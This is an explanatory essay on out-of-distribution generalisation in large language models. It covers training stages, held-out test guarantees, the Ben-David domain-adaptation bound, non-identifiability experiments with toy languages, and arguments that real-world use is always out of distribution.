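# Out-of-distribution generalisation in large language models, and whether it requires fluid intelligence and improvisation

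## How language models learn, and what it means to generalise

Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on cases unlike the ones a machine-learning system learned from. The term comes from statistics, where a distribution describes which cases occur and how often. This kind of generalisation matters for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them on a fixed stock of material and then release them to people who may ask for anything. Researchers disagree about how well these models handle what is new to them, and about what kind of ability that takes. To follow the disagreement, a reader needs to know roughly how language models are made and what machine-learning theory guarantees about their performance after training.

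### From next-token prediction to agents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unbelievable", for example, might be split into "un", "believ" and "able". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again. The model's weights, a long list of numbers, determine what the function does. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion of them.

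Training sets the model's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, a program runs the model over an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. It reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For a single token, −log p is close to 0 if the model was nearly certain of the correct token, 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 6.9 if it gave it one in a thousand. DeepSeek (2026) pretrained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens.

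Counting is a simple way to get the best possible score on the training text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the ideal solution as a table that lists how often each token followed each string in the data. Such a table would do very well on "the United States of", but it would usually have no entry for the last forty words of somebody's email, because nobody had written those forty words before. A language model still returns probabilities there, and they are often good. So every working language model generalises in the thin sense that it succeeds on cases absent from the training data. The debate is about cases that differ from the data in some deeper way.

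After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the number of examples at anywhere from thousands to millions. Developers then use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which the model produces an answer, a scoring program rates it, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek carried out both steps separately for areas such as mathematics, coding and work as an agent, then trained one model to match the resulting specialists. A model's training distribution includes all of these stages, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to tell what is new to a given model.

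After training, a model's weights normally stop changing. If an AI agent solves a customer's tricky problem and the same problem comes back a day later, the agent has to work it out again, as Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job*. They develop a memory product for such agents, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but they give standard reasons for not updating the weights: retraining is expensive, it can wipe out older skills, and each new version needs its own safety checks.

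There are exceptions in the laboratory. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a mid-sized open model access to its own weights and to its graded answers on practice problems. One of the model's edits raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems that it had not seen before. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made edits that wrecked them. DeepSeek still lists online learning, in which a model would keep learning while in use, among future paradigms.

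The text a model receives can change from one use to the next. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training a fact into the weights before asking about it with putting the fact in the prompt beside the question, without changing the weights. When a model learns a whole task from material in the prompt, researchers call it in-context learning. This learning lasts only as long as the material stays in the prompt.

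The model's own output also becomes part of its input. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought first. This matters for unfamiliar problems because a task can be new as a whole even when each step is routine. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) analyses this case mathematically.

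An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and receiving the results. The software that makes this possible is called the harness. If the model writes a request for a literature search, the harness runs the search, appends the results to the text and lets the model continue. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* that the harness also controls where notes are kept, how the agent recovers from failures and when it stops.

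The software around a model can decide whether a task succeeds. Liu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance to prove a conjecture in number theory when used through its ordinary web interface. The same model needed no human guidance in a harness that Liu's collaborators built, which included a separate agent to check the proofs. Claims about whether a model can handle something new should therefore specify the software used with it.

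### What a test score guarantees

Suppose that all the cases a model will meet come from one distribution, P. The model's true error is its average error over P. *Generalization*, a chapter in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that nobody knows the exact form of P, so nobody can calculate the true error. Developers estimate it by keeping a random part of their data out of training and counting the model's mistakes on that part afterwards.

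The estimate is good for the same reason that opinion polls work. If the test holds n independent cases, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. To be 95% sure that the true rate is less than one percentage point worse than the measured one, set t to 0.01 and require the expression to be no more than 0.05. That gives n ≥ ln(20)/0.0002, or about 15,000 cases. 1cademy's *Sample Complexity for Error Estimation*, a study note on the same textbook, arrives at this figure too, and at about 10,000 by a rougher approximation. So a model that gets 8% of 15,000 test cases wrong will very probably get less than 9% wrong in use. It makes no difference how large the model is or how it reaches its answers. (The developers must not have used the test cases to choose or tune the model. If they did, the cases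 no longer count as fresh.)

Related theorems use a model's error on its training data to bound its true error. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, for many types of model, enough training examples will bring the two errors as close together as desired. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for networks large enough to fit their training data completely. In practice, people rely on tests with held-out data.

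The theorems hold "for any data generating distribution" P, but the sample and the new cases must come from the same P. Cases that look bizarre to a person may still be in distribution, provided the sample contained bizarre cases in the right proportion. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows this with language models that grade the output of other models. One of its certificates covers a collection of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The certificate no longer holds if someone changes the mix of prompts, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text), the model being judged or even its sampling settings.

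### Two-digit sums and six-digit sums

Suppose a small model has learned to add two-digit numbers. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. Its developer trained it on 8,000 of them, picked at random, and it adds 99% of the other 2,000 correctly. Users can expect about the same accuracy on two-digit sums of the same kind. But the test doesn't measure how accurately the model adds six-digit numbers, such as 482,915 + 337,608. The process that generated the test gives six-digit sums a probability of zero, so a test of any size generated this way would contain none.

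Two programs can both score perfectly on two-digit sums, one by looking up answers in a table of 10,000 and the other by adding column by column and carrying. No test on two-digit sums will tell them apart. On six-digit sums, the table has no answers, while the column method is still always right. A trained network could resemble either program, or some mixture of the two that no programmer would think of writing.

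Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, ran a very similar experiment, with three-digit sums as the unfamiliar case. A tiny GPT-style model trained on all 10,000 two-digit pairs, in the form 49+07=056, and got 92% of them right. On the simplest set of three-digit sums it got 0.02%. It got only 0.08% on the original two-digit sums when each number had an extra zero in front, as in 049+007=0056, even though the arithmetic was identical and only the positions of the digits had changed. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the zero-padded sums to 44%, but accuracy on three-digit sums stayed at zero.

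Part of the reason is that a model can learn a shortcut. When two two-digit numbers are added, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't. A model can use that digit only to mark whether there was a carry and never be wrong in training, but this doesn't work outside the training distribution. Shintani examined the scores that a version of the model assigned to each possible digit and found that, on three-digit sums, it scored the 0 or 1 marking the carry much higher than the true digit.

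An ordinary held-out test could have missed the problem. Shintani tried a crude method that only collects single-column rules from the training examples (which digit results from adding two digits, with or without a carry) and applies them. It scored 100% when a random fifth of the two-digit sums was held out, but zero when the held-out sums were those with sustained carrying.

A toy network is weak evidence about large models, because their training text contains many six-digit sums. But the difficulty also appears in larger networks and with longer numbers. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains models on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tests them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. It notes that standard transformers, the network design behind most language models, struggle with such a jump unless the input marks each digit's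 place.

Training on related tasks or with tools can help a model solve problems longer than those it practised. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models that practised only addition, with the digits in reverse order, failed on numbers longer than those in their training. Models that also practised longer versions of related tasks, such as adding digits while ignoring the carries, could add longer numbers. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports a larger jump in multiplication. Mamba, a network with a different design from those models, had learned to use a tool. It trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and remained accurate at 1,000 digits.

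*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) sets a very strict standard for generalisation, under which a model that has learned 16-digit addition should be right at 100 digits, or at a million, and one that is right 95% of the time has not understood addition at all. This seems too strict as a general standard. People who understand addition still make mistakes in long sums, and most of what people want from language models has no exact rule to check against. Outside arithmetic, generalisation is a matter of degree and has to be measured.

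Measurements of this kind also carry over poorly from one test set to another. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how accuracy figures for image classifiers fail to carry over even between similar datasets, though the ranking of the classifiers mostly stays the same. Results for language models are less consistent. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) repeatedly scored two open model families, OLMo2 and OPT, on several unfamiliar test sets during further training. After allowing for performance on familiar material, they found that doing well on one unfamiliar set sometimes went with doing well on another and sometimes with doing worse, depending on the model. Both families are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the finding may not hold for the strongest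 systems, but it is still a good reason to look at many kinds of unfamiliar case before drawing a conclusion from any of them.

### Two questions

We can only find out whether current models cope with unfamiliar cases by testing them, because the guarantee doesn't settle the question. People often say that coping with such cases requires intuition, improvisation and fluid intelligence, the ability to work out problems for which one has no learned solution. A model may need all of these to generalise, or it may get a long way without some of them.

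As of December 2026, the strongest models produce results that no training text contained. Liu's notes record that in November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with the company's model Claude and released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The notes also record that several leading models missed an error in a number-theory proof through twelve rounds of review, and that an older model then found it when run in a harness built for checking proofs.

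## What counts as out of distribution for a language model

A held-out test supports conclusions only about new cases from the same distribution. To reason about other cases, researchers need a way to describe how two distributions differ. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a standard one. It treats a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a labelling rule that gives the right answer to each input. If p(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer to it, then a distribution shift is a change in p(x), p(y|x) or both between training and use.

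### Kinds of shift

Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that is trained on existing users' email and then used for a new user. If the new user gets far more email about mortgages than the others did, but agrees with them about what is spam, only the distribution of inputs, p(x), has changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

Now suppose the new user enjoys the shop newsletters that everyone else marked as spam. The same message now has a different right answer, so p(y|x) has changed. Tian (2024) calls this "posterior drift" in the course slides *Lecture 2*. For a language model, the right answer to a tax question can change when a parliament amends the tax code. Zhao counts new laws and new software tools among the shifts that language models face, and also treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution. A model that learned to write what one automated grader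 scored highly may do badly with another grader, even on the same questions.

A rule can also seem to change because the text leaves something out. "Can I turn right on a red light?" usually has one answer in the United States and another in Europe. A model trained mostly on American questions would learn to say yes, which would mislead mostly European users even though neither the wording of the question nor the traffic laws had changed. Because p(y|x) is an average of p(y|x,z) over the unstated facts z, it can shift when those facts become more or less common. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that established methods for handling shift correct only for what a model can capture from the text, and so miss the effect of unstated facts.

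Some new inputs are new combinations of known parts. A model may have been trained on thousands of recipes and sonnets, but never on a recipe written as a sonnet. Handling such inputs successfully is called compositional generalisation, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines as the ability to recombine learned elements systematically.

Other problems need more steps than any problem in training. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, give the example of Roman numerals. A model trained on II, IV and XX may recognise each directly, but LXXXIX has to be worked out as 50 + 30 + 9. The number of steps is different from the length of the input, since a short logic puzzle can take more steps than a very long row of identical letters. They propose defining reasoning ability as success under this kind of shift, and point out that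 more training data can't remove the shift, because there is always a problem with a longer solution. Their measure is hard to apply, though. What counts as one step depends on what the solver has already learned, and their formal version uses the length of the shortest program for a solution, which no general method can compute, so in practice they count steps instead.

Formally, the sonnet recipe and LXXXIX are both new inputs under the old rule, and the notation with p(x) and p(y|x) can't distinguish them from an email about mortgages. They differ in what a system has to do to get the answer, and a theory based only on the distributions leaves this out.

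### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a yes-or-no rule, such as a spam filter, can do after a shift:

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½d + λ

Here d measures the distance between the old and new inputs. Any two rules that the learning method could have produced disagree on some share of old cases and some share of new ones, and ½d is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest total that any one of these rules can achieve when its error on old cases is added to its error on new ones. If a filter gets 2% of old email wrong, ½d is 5%, and the rule with the lowest total error gets 1% of old email and 1% of new email wrong, then the filter will get at most 2 + 5 + 2 = 9% of new email wrong.

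The filter can be wrong on new email only where the best joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on new email at most ½d more often than on old email, by the definition of d. They can disagree on old email only where one of them is wrong. Adding up these errors proves the bound.

The λ term covers changes of rule. If newsletters make up 20% of everybody's email, and the old and new users disagree about all of them, any single filter must be wrong about each newsletter for either the old users or the new ones. So λ is at least 20%, and training on the old users' email alone can't be relied on to produce a good filter for the new users.

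A model can still perform well when the bound is large. Suppose the two programs for adding two-digit numbers, one using a table of answers and the other adding column by column, are used to check whether a given sum is correct. The table program rejects any sum it can't find. The programs give the same answer for every two-digit sum but opposite answers for every correct six-digit sum. If the learning method could have produced either program, ½d is therefore 1 on correct six-digit sums, its highest possible value. The bound then permits an error rate of 100%, even for the column program, which makes no mistakes.

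Ben-David and colleagues show that d can be estimated without knowing any right answers, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The harder this is, the closer the two distributions are. But the method needs samples of both, and outsiders have no sample of the training text if the developer doesn't disclose it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* argued in 2022 that this made it hard to tell whether the impressive examples in developers' own papers showed generalisation at all.

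Developers who have the text face other problems. The number of samples needed grows with the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, which is the largest number of cases that those rules can label in every possible way. By the theorem's formula, a VC dimension of only 1,000 requires about 60 million samples from each side to bring the sampling error below 0.1, and the rules a large network can learn have a far higher VC dimension. Measuring λ would require the right answers to the new cases and a search through every rule the network could have learned. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small in useful applications, but don't estimate it.

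Researchers can still measure part of the shift if they control one stage of training, as Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They took English prompts from a collection of a million sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, and grouped them by date, type of user and place. They scored the similarity between groups on a scale that starts at 0, where lower scores mean less similar texts. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, only 0.05. They then fine-tuned three small open models on one group's prompts and compared them with copies fine-tuned on a second group's prompts. When both answered new prompts from the second group, a judging model preferred the answer from the copy fine-tuned on that group in 73% of comparisons.

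The 73% figure is how often the mismatched model lost. It doesn't measure how much quality dropped, because a worse answer counts as a loss however small the difference. The distances are also measured only to the fine-tuning prompts, so they don't account for the much larger body of text the models had already learned from in pretraining.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that even unlimited training text would not determine how a language model behaves on text outside it. They start from the expected loss, which is the sum of p(x) × −log q(x) over all sequences, where p(x) is the probability that sequence x occurs and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. A sequence that never occurs has p(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. So two models can both have the lowest possible loss and still respond differently to a prompt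 that never occurs. Statisticians call such models non-identifiable, because the data can't single out one of them.

Reizinger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny artificial language. Each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. Every string therefore follows a counting rule (as many a's as b's) and an order rule (no a after a b). Given the prompt aa, all perfect models of the language return the same probabilities. No string in the language begins with abaa, because it breaks the order rule, but a user can still type it and the network must return something. The network could add bb, which keeps the counting rule by making three of each letter, or it could stop at once or write thirty more a's. Its loss on strings from the language is the same in each case.

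They trained small transformers on the language and gave them eight-letter prompts that broke the order rule. The networks kept the counting rule 43.7% of the time, against zero before training. A version given extra practice at completing such prompts wrongly kept it 0% of the time, and a version given extra practice at completing them correctly kept it 83% of the time. On ordinary strings, the three losses were almost the same, at 0.0215, 0.0223 and 0.0199 respectively. The two altered versions had practised on broken prompts, so their scores don't measure generalisation, but they do show that models with almost the same loss on ordinary strings can behave very differently on broken prompts.

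Since neither the data nor the loss favours the counting rule on broken prompts, Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of a network design and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* with five network designs and six artificial languages. On the same language of a's and b's, transformers kept the counting rule on 66% of broken prompts. LSTMs, an older design, managed 38% and Mamba 30%, although both had a slightly better loss than the transformers. On a language of b's followed by an even number of a's, LSTMs kept the evenness rule every time and transformers only 7% of the time, again with nearly equal losses. (The transformers kept it only 16% of the time on familiar prompts too, so this wasn't purely a failure to extrapolate.)

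Few strings in real text have a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. Suppose some type of prompt turns up in one document in a billion, and one model gives the right continuation half the probability that another model does. Their average losses then differ by 0.69 billionths, which no test would detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning. In a simplified statistical model of text, they start with a distribution that allows a task to be learned from examples in the prompt. They then construct a second distribution that gets the answer wrong, and show that the difference in loss between the two becomes arbitrarily small as prompts get longer.

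It also isn't obvious that keeping the counting rule is the right response to abaa, because the training data contain no instructions for repairing a broken string. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that an ideal model would prefer simple explanations of its training data, giving each one a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. An explanation whose program is one bit longer would start with half the weight. This is a reasonable standard, although nobody can compute K in general. With a real user, the standard is usually what the user wanted. Either way, judging whether a response to an unfamiliar case is a success requires a standard from outside the training distribution.

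### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often put the same worry in geometrical terms, saying that neural networks can interpolate between the examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. This is usually made precise with the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points. For numbers on a line, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

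Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, by this definition, nearly everything a modern network does is extrapolation. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the earlier points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and 6 × 10^27 for 200. This happens because a point falls outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the data in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has very many directions.

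Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained image network's internal representations and kept 30 of their 512 dimensions, chosen at random. Only 1% of the ordinary held-out test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell inside the hull of the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the test cases come from the training distribution. So being outside the hull doesn't make a case out of distribution, and it doesn't predict failure.

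*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) discusses a different notion of interpolation, proposed by François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzle tests. Natural data seem to lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Photographs of one face as it turns, for example, vary along a single curve through the space of all possible images. A network could learn that curve and interpolate along it even if each new photograph fell outside the convex hull of the training data. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, and that networks are likely to extrapolate poorly beyond the surface.

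Whether an input is out of distribution also depends on how we describe the data. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received. The training data contained only even numbers, and the network worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so handling it looks like interpolation. But in binary, every even number ends in 0 and 7 ends in 1, so 7 lies outside the convex hull of the training data.

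A more useful question is how far a case lies from the training data, and in what respect. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that its image-classification test images all fell outside the hull, but that the extent of the extrapolation was "significant yet limited". For text, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, measure the distance from a prompt to the nearest sequence in the training data. One measure they mention counts the positions at which two sequences differ. By that count, "turn left" is very close to "turn right" and far from a paraphrase of itself, so the choice of measure matters a good deal. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, concludes that generalisation is a continuous spectrum, and that the question is how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. On this view, how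 well a model handles a case also depends on how heavily its developers trained it on similar ones.

### Deciding what is unfamiliar before the test

Without an agreed way to measure distance from the training data, people can decide whether a task was "out of distribution" after seeing how the model did. They can put any failure down to the task being outside the training distribution, and any success down to the model recombining things from inside it. The training text of a large model covers a great deal of what people have written, so if every recombination of it counts as inside, hardly any task is outside. Used this way, the phrase explains nothing, because it doesn't predict which tasks a model will fail.

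This is a good objection to diagnosing the problem after the fact. But researchers can also decide what will be unfamiliar before they run the model and predict that accuracy will fall as unfamiliarity rises, which the results could disprove.

The cleanest way to make text out of distribution is to add something the training data lacks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain essentially no typos, then adds typos to a chosen percentage of the words to set the size of the shift. The method requires control over the training data, so it mostly suits small models. A result about typos in children's stories also may not carry over to anything else.

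A simple way to test large models out of distribution is to use material newer than their training data, which they can't have memorised. But new documents may closely resemble old ones. In Seegmiller and Preum's data, prompts from different periods were much more alike than prompts from different places. Still, the measured shift and the fine-tuned models' losses both grew as the gap in time widened, as one would expect if the distribution changes over time.

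How often something appeared in the training text is a finer measure than whether it appeared at all. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* describes experiments in which researchers varied how often particular words appeared in the training text, or removed certain grammatical constructions, then tested whether the model had learned the grammar anyway. It also warns that when the training text is secret, researchers cannot be sure an invented word is new to the model.

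A test can also change a familiar rule and state the new one in the prompt. In base nine, for example, 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62. Base ten is far more common in writing, and a model that falls back on it will answer 62. The mistakes therefore show whether the model used the common rule instead of the stated one.

Any of these tests can stop being out of distribution as newer models are trained. Zhao notes that a model may look robust because a benchmark happens to resemble its pretraining data. According to shash42, keeping the exact questions secret is no longer enough, since developers who know only the type of question can produce matching training data.

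### Whether one test predicts another

A model that passes a test designed to be unfamiliar may not cope with other unfamiliar cases. Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent relation between models' scores on different unfamiliar test sets. They fine-tuned the models on at most 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others. The models had to decide how two sentences are logically related, for instance whether the second follows from the first.

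The largest OPT model, trained on the SNLI dataset, scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, an unfamiliar dataset. On PAWS, which is full of sentence pairs that share most of their words, it scored 49.7%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. The largest OLMo2 model did about as well on MNLI, at 84.1%, and much better on PAWS, at 69.6%. But on SciTail, a dataset built from science questions, it scored 60.7%, well below the OPT model's 76.8%. On MNLI alone, the two models would have seemed about equally good at generalising.

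Larger models tended to score higher on most of the test sets, so a good score on one is some evidence of good scores on the others. The inconsistency appeared once Boglioni and colleagues allowed for how well a model had learned the original task. At many points during fine-tuning, they used the model's score on familiar data to predict its score on each unfamiliar test set, recorded how far the real score was above or below the prediction, and compared these differences across test sets. The links between test sets didn't get stronger as models got larger, up to about 30 billion weights.

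The study covers only one task, and the team couldn't establish whether the models' pretraining data included the test sets. Its result still fits the non-identifiability argument. Models that perform equally well on familiar text can have learned different rules, and each new test set may expose a different one. A good score under one kind of shift is therefore only weak evidence about performance under another, and a claim that a model generalises out of distribution should specify the kind of shift.

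## The argument that acting in the real world is always out of distribution

Some researchers don't ask which kind of shift a model will face, because they think the real world supplies all of them. On their view, a model in use keeps meeting unfamiliar cases, however much data its developers collected. The argument has four steps:

1. The world holds more kinds of situation than any body of data can cover.
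2. The world also changes, partly in response to the systems that people deploy in it.
3. A system that depends on resemblance to its training data fails where the resemblance fails.
4. So nobody can rely on such a system in the world.

People who defend parts of this argument reach conclusions of very different strength. Some conclude only that language models will always make some mistakes, and others that no machine will ever match human intelligence. (Whether unfamiliar cases call for fluid intelligence is a separate matter.)

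### More situations than data

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, distinguishes two assumptions about what a general-purpose system will face. Under the Open World assumption, the system must handle unbounded space and time, and tasks that nobody specified when building it. An AI exploring another planet, for example, can't expect conditions there to be like those on Earth. Under the Closed World assumption, the training and test distributions match, and more data can make errors rare.

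Xu argues that in an open world no finite amount of experience can guarantee correct answers. The standard illustration is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which a farmer feeds at the same time every day, so that it still expects to be fed on the day he kills it. A second model trained to catch the first one's mistakes would have the same weakness, since it would also meet cases unlike its own training data. A model also cannot answer "I don't know" to everything outside its records, because someone who has told it that 1+1=2 and that x\*2=x+x will expect it to work out 1\*2.

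This supports a fairly modest conclusion, because Xu calls such errors inevitable but doesn't estimate how common they are. Even a system that makes one mistake in a million cases has no guarantee against error. Xu also accepts that people make the same kind of error, and that the world must be at least partly stable, since nothing could adapt to it otherwise.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's related "big world hypothesis" is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it. According to a 2023 talk abstract on the website of Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, such an agent can't represent the best possible policy (the best rule for choosing an action in each situation). So even complete data about the world wouldn't be enough, because the agent couldn't store it all and would have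 to keep some knowledge and forget the rest.

Faster computers may not close the gap. Javed and Sutton argue that the world grows more complex as computing power grows. For instance, a shopping agent may have to bargain with other agents as capable as itself. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes a setting in which any agent, whatever its capacity, is limited because it is part of its environment. It also notes that when an agent is small relative to its world, the best solutions keep adapting. This is a difficulty for language models, whose weights normally stop changing after training.

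*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this picture with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, who think that models trained on different data are converging on the same representation of reality. If they are right, an agent trained in rich enough simulations should work in the real world immediately. An agent far smaller than its environment can also do well if most of the environment doesn't affect its task. For example, an agent that books train tickets can ignore nearly everything in the world.

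Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call distribution shift "the rule rather than the exception" once large models are in open-world use. They describe a use as open-ended if its designers can't list or bound the shifts that may occur. Several shifts can also occur at once, such as when a doctor asks about a new drug for a group of patients that the training data barely covered, in a format the model hasn't practised.

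Wang and colleagues point out that a method covering only shifts chosen at design time can't cover open-ended use. This is true by the definition of "open-ended". Somebody still has to measure how often the uncovered cases turn up and how badly a model handles them.

### Change, and change in response

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that people and their surroundings are complex systems, and that the behaviour of such systems isn't ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. As an example of a non-ergodic process, they borrow a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability.

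Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, then after 100 rounds the average wealth is about £13,150 and the typical player has 52p.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can draw an adequate sample from a process like human behaviour. The cases a model is used on will always include some from outside its training distribution, so low error in training and testing doesn't guarantee low error in use.

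The gamble doesn't show this, because anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out the two multipliers and their odds, and correctly predict that a player who keeps going will probably end up with almost nothing. Wealth in the gamble is non-ergodic, but the multipliers that drive it never change. Landgrebe and Smith say the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, because those can't be treated as regular in this way. That may be true, but non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish it.

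They also allow that mathematics can model complex systems partially and for limited purposes. A partial model is often enough to act on, as with weather forecasts. Some guarantees also still hold after a shift. For example, the Ben-David bound limits a model's error on the new inputs if they are close to the old ones and some single rule works well on both.

They predict that machines won't cope with token sequences absent from the training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because language models handle such sequences in nearly every conversation.

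Landgrebe and Smith reach the same conclusion by a different argument in their earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They reason that a machine with general intelligence would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system, that this would require a mathematical model able to predict the brain's behaviour, and that no such model of a complex system is possible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice with current mathematics. It is also doubtful that a machine needs to emulate the brain just to act competently, since a program can add up a column of figures without a model of an accountant's brain.

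Landgrebe and Smith's argument from Goodhart's law is stronger. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Landgrebe and Smith apply the law to benchmarks, whose scores mean less once developers optimise for them, but it also applies to systems in use. When a spam filter blocks a phrase, spammers have a reason to stop using it, and data collected before the filter's release can't contain their reactions to it. This doesn't affect every task, though, because arithmetic and train timetables don't change in response to a system the way spammers, fraudsters and competitors do.

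### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Xu's argument depends on the premise that models handle unfamiliar cases badly. Xu supports this premise with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s. Roughly, the theorem is that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every possible world.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorems with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, somebody predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not-tasty days. The rule "always predict tasty" makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in the last. That is 12 mistakes in 24 predictions,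 an average error of one half. All 128 possible rules have the same average error, including those that predict the past will continue and those that predict the opposite.

Xu infers that, without an assumption about the test cases, nobody can say that one learned mapping from inputs to outputs is better than another. The argument's weak point is that it averages over every possible world. If all eight histories get equal weight, the third bowl is as likely to be bad as good even after two tasty ones. In a longer series weighted the same way, this would still be true after a thousand tasty bowls. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

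Real-world data has far more structure than random data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure structure by the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. Real datasets are highly compressible, but fewer than one in 6 × 10^29 random bit strings has a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string itself.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave higher probabilities to number sequences that follow simple rules, and even GPT models with random weights did too. Networks designed for images could learn from tables on unrelated subjects, such as airline delays, once the team had rearranged the tables as images.

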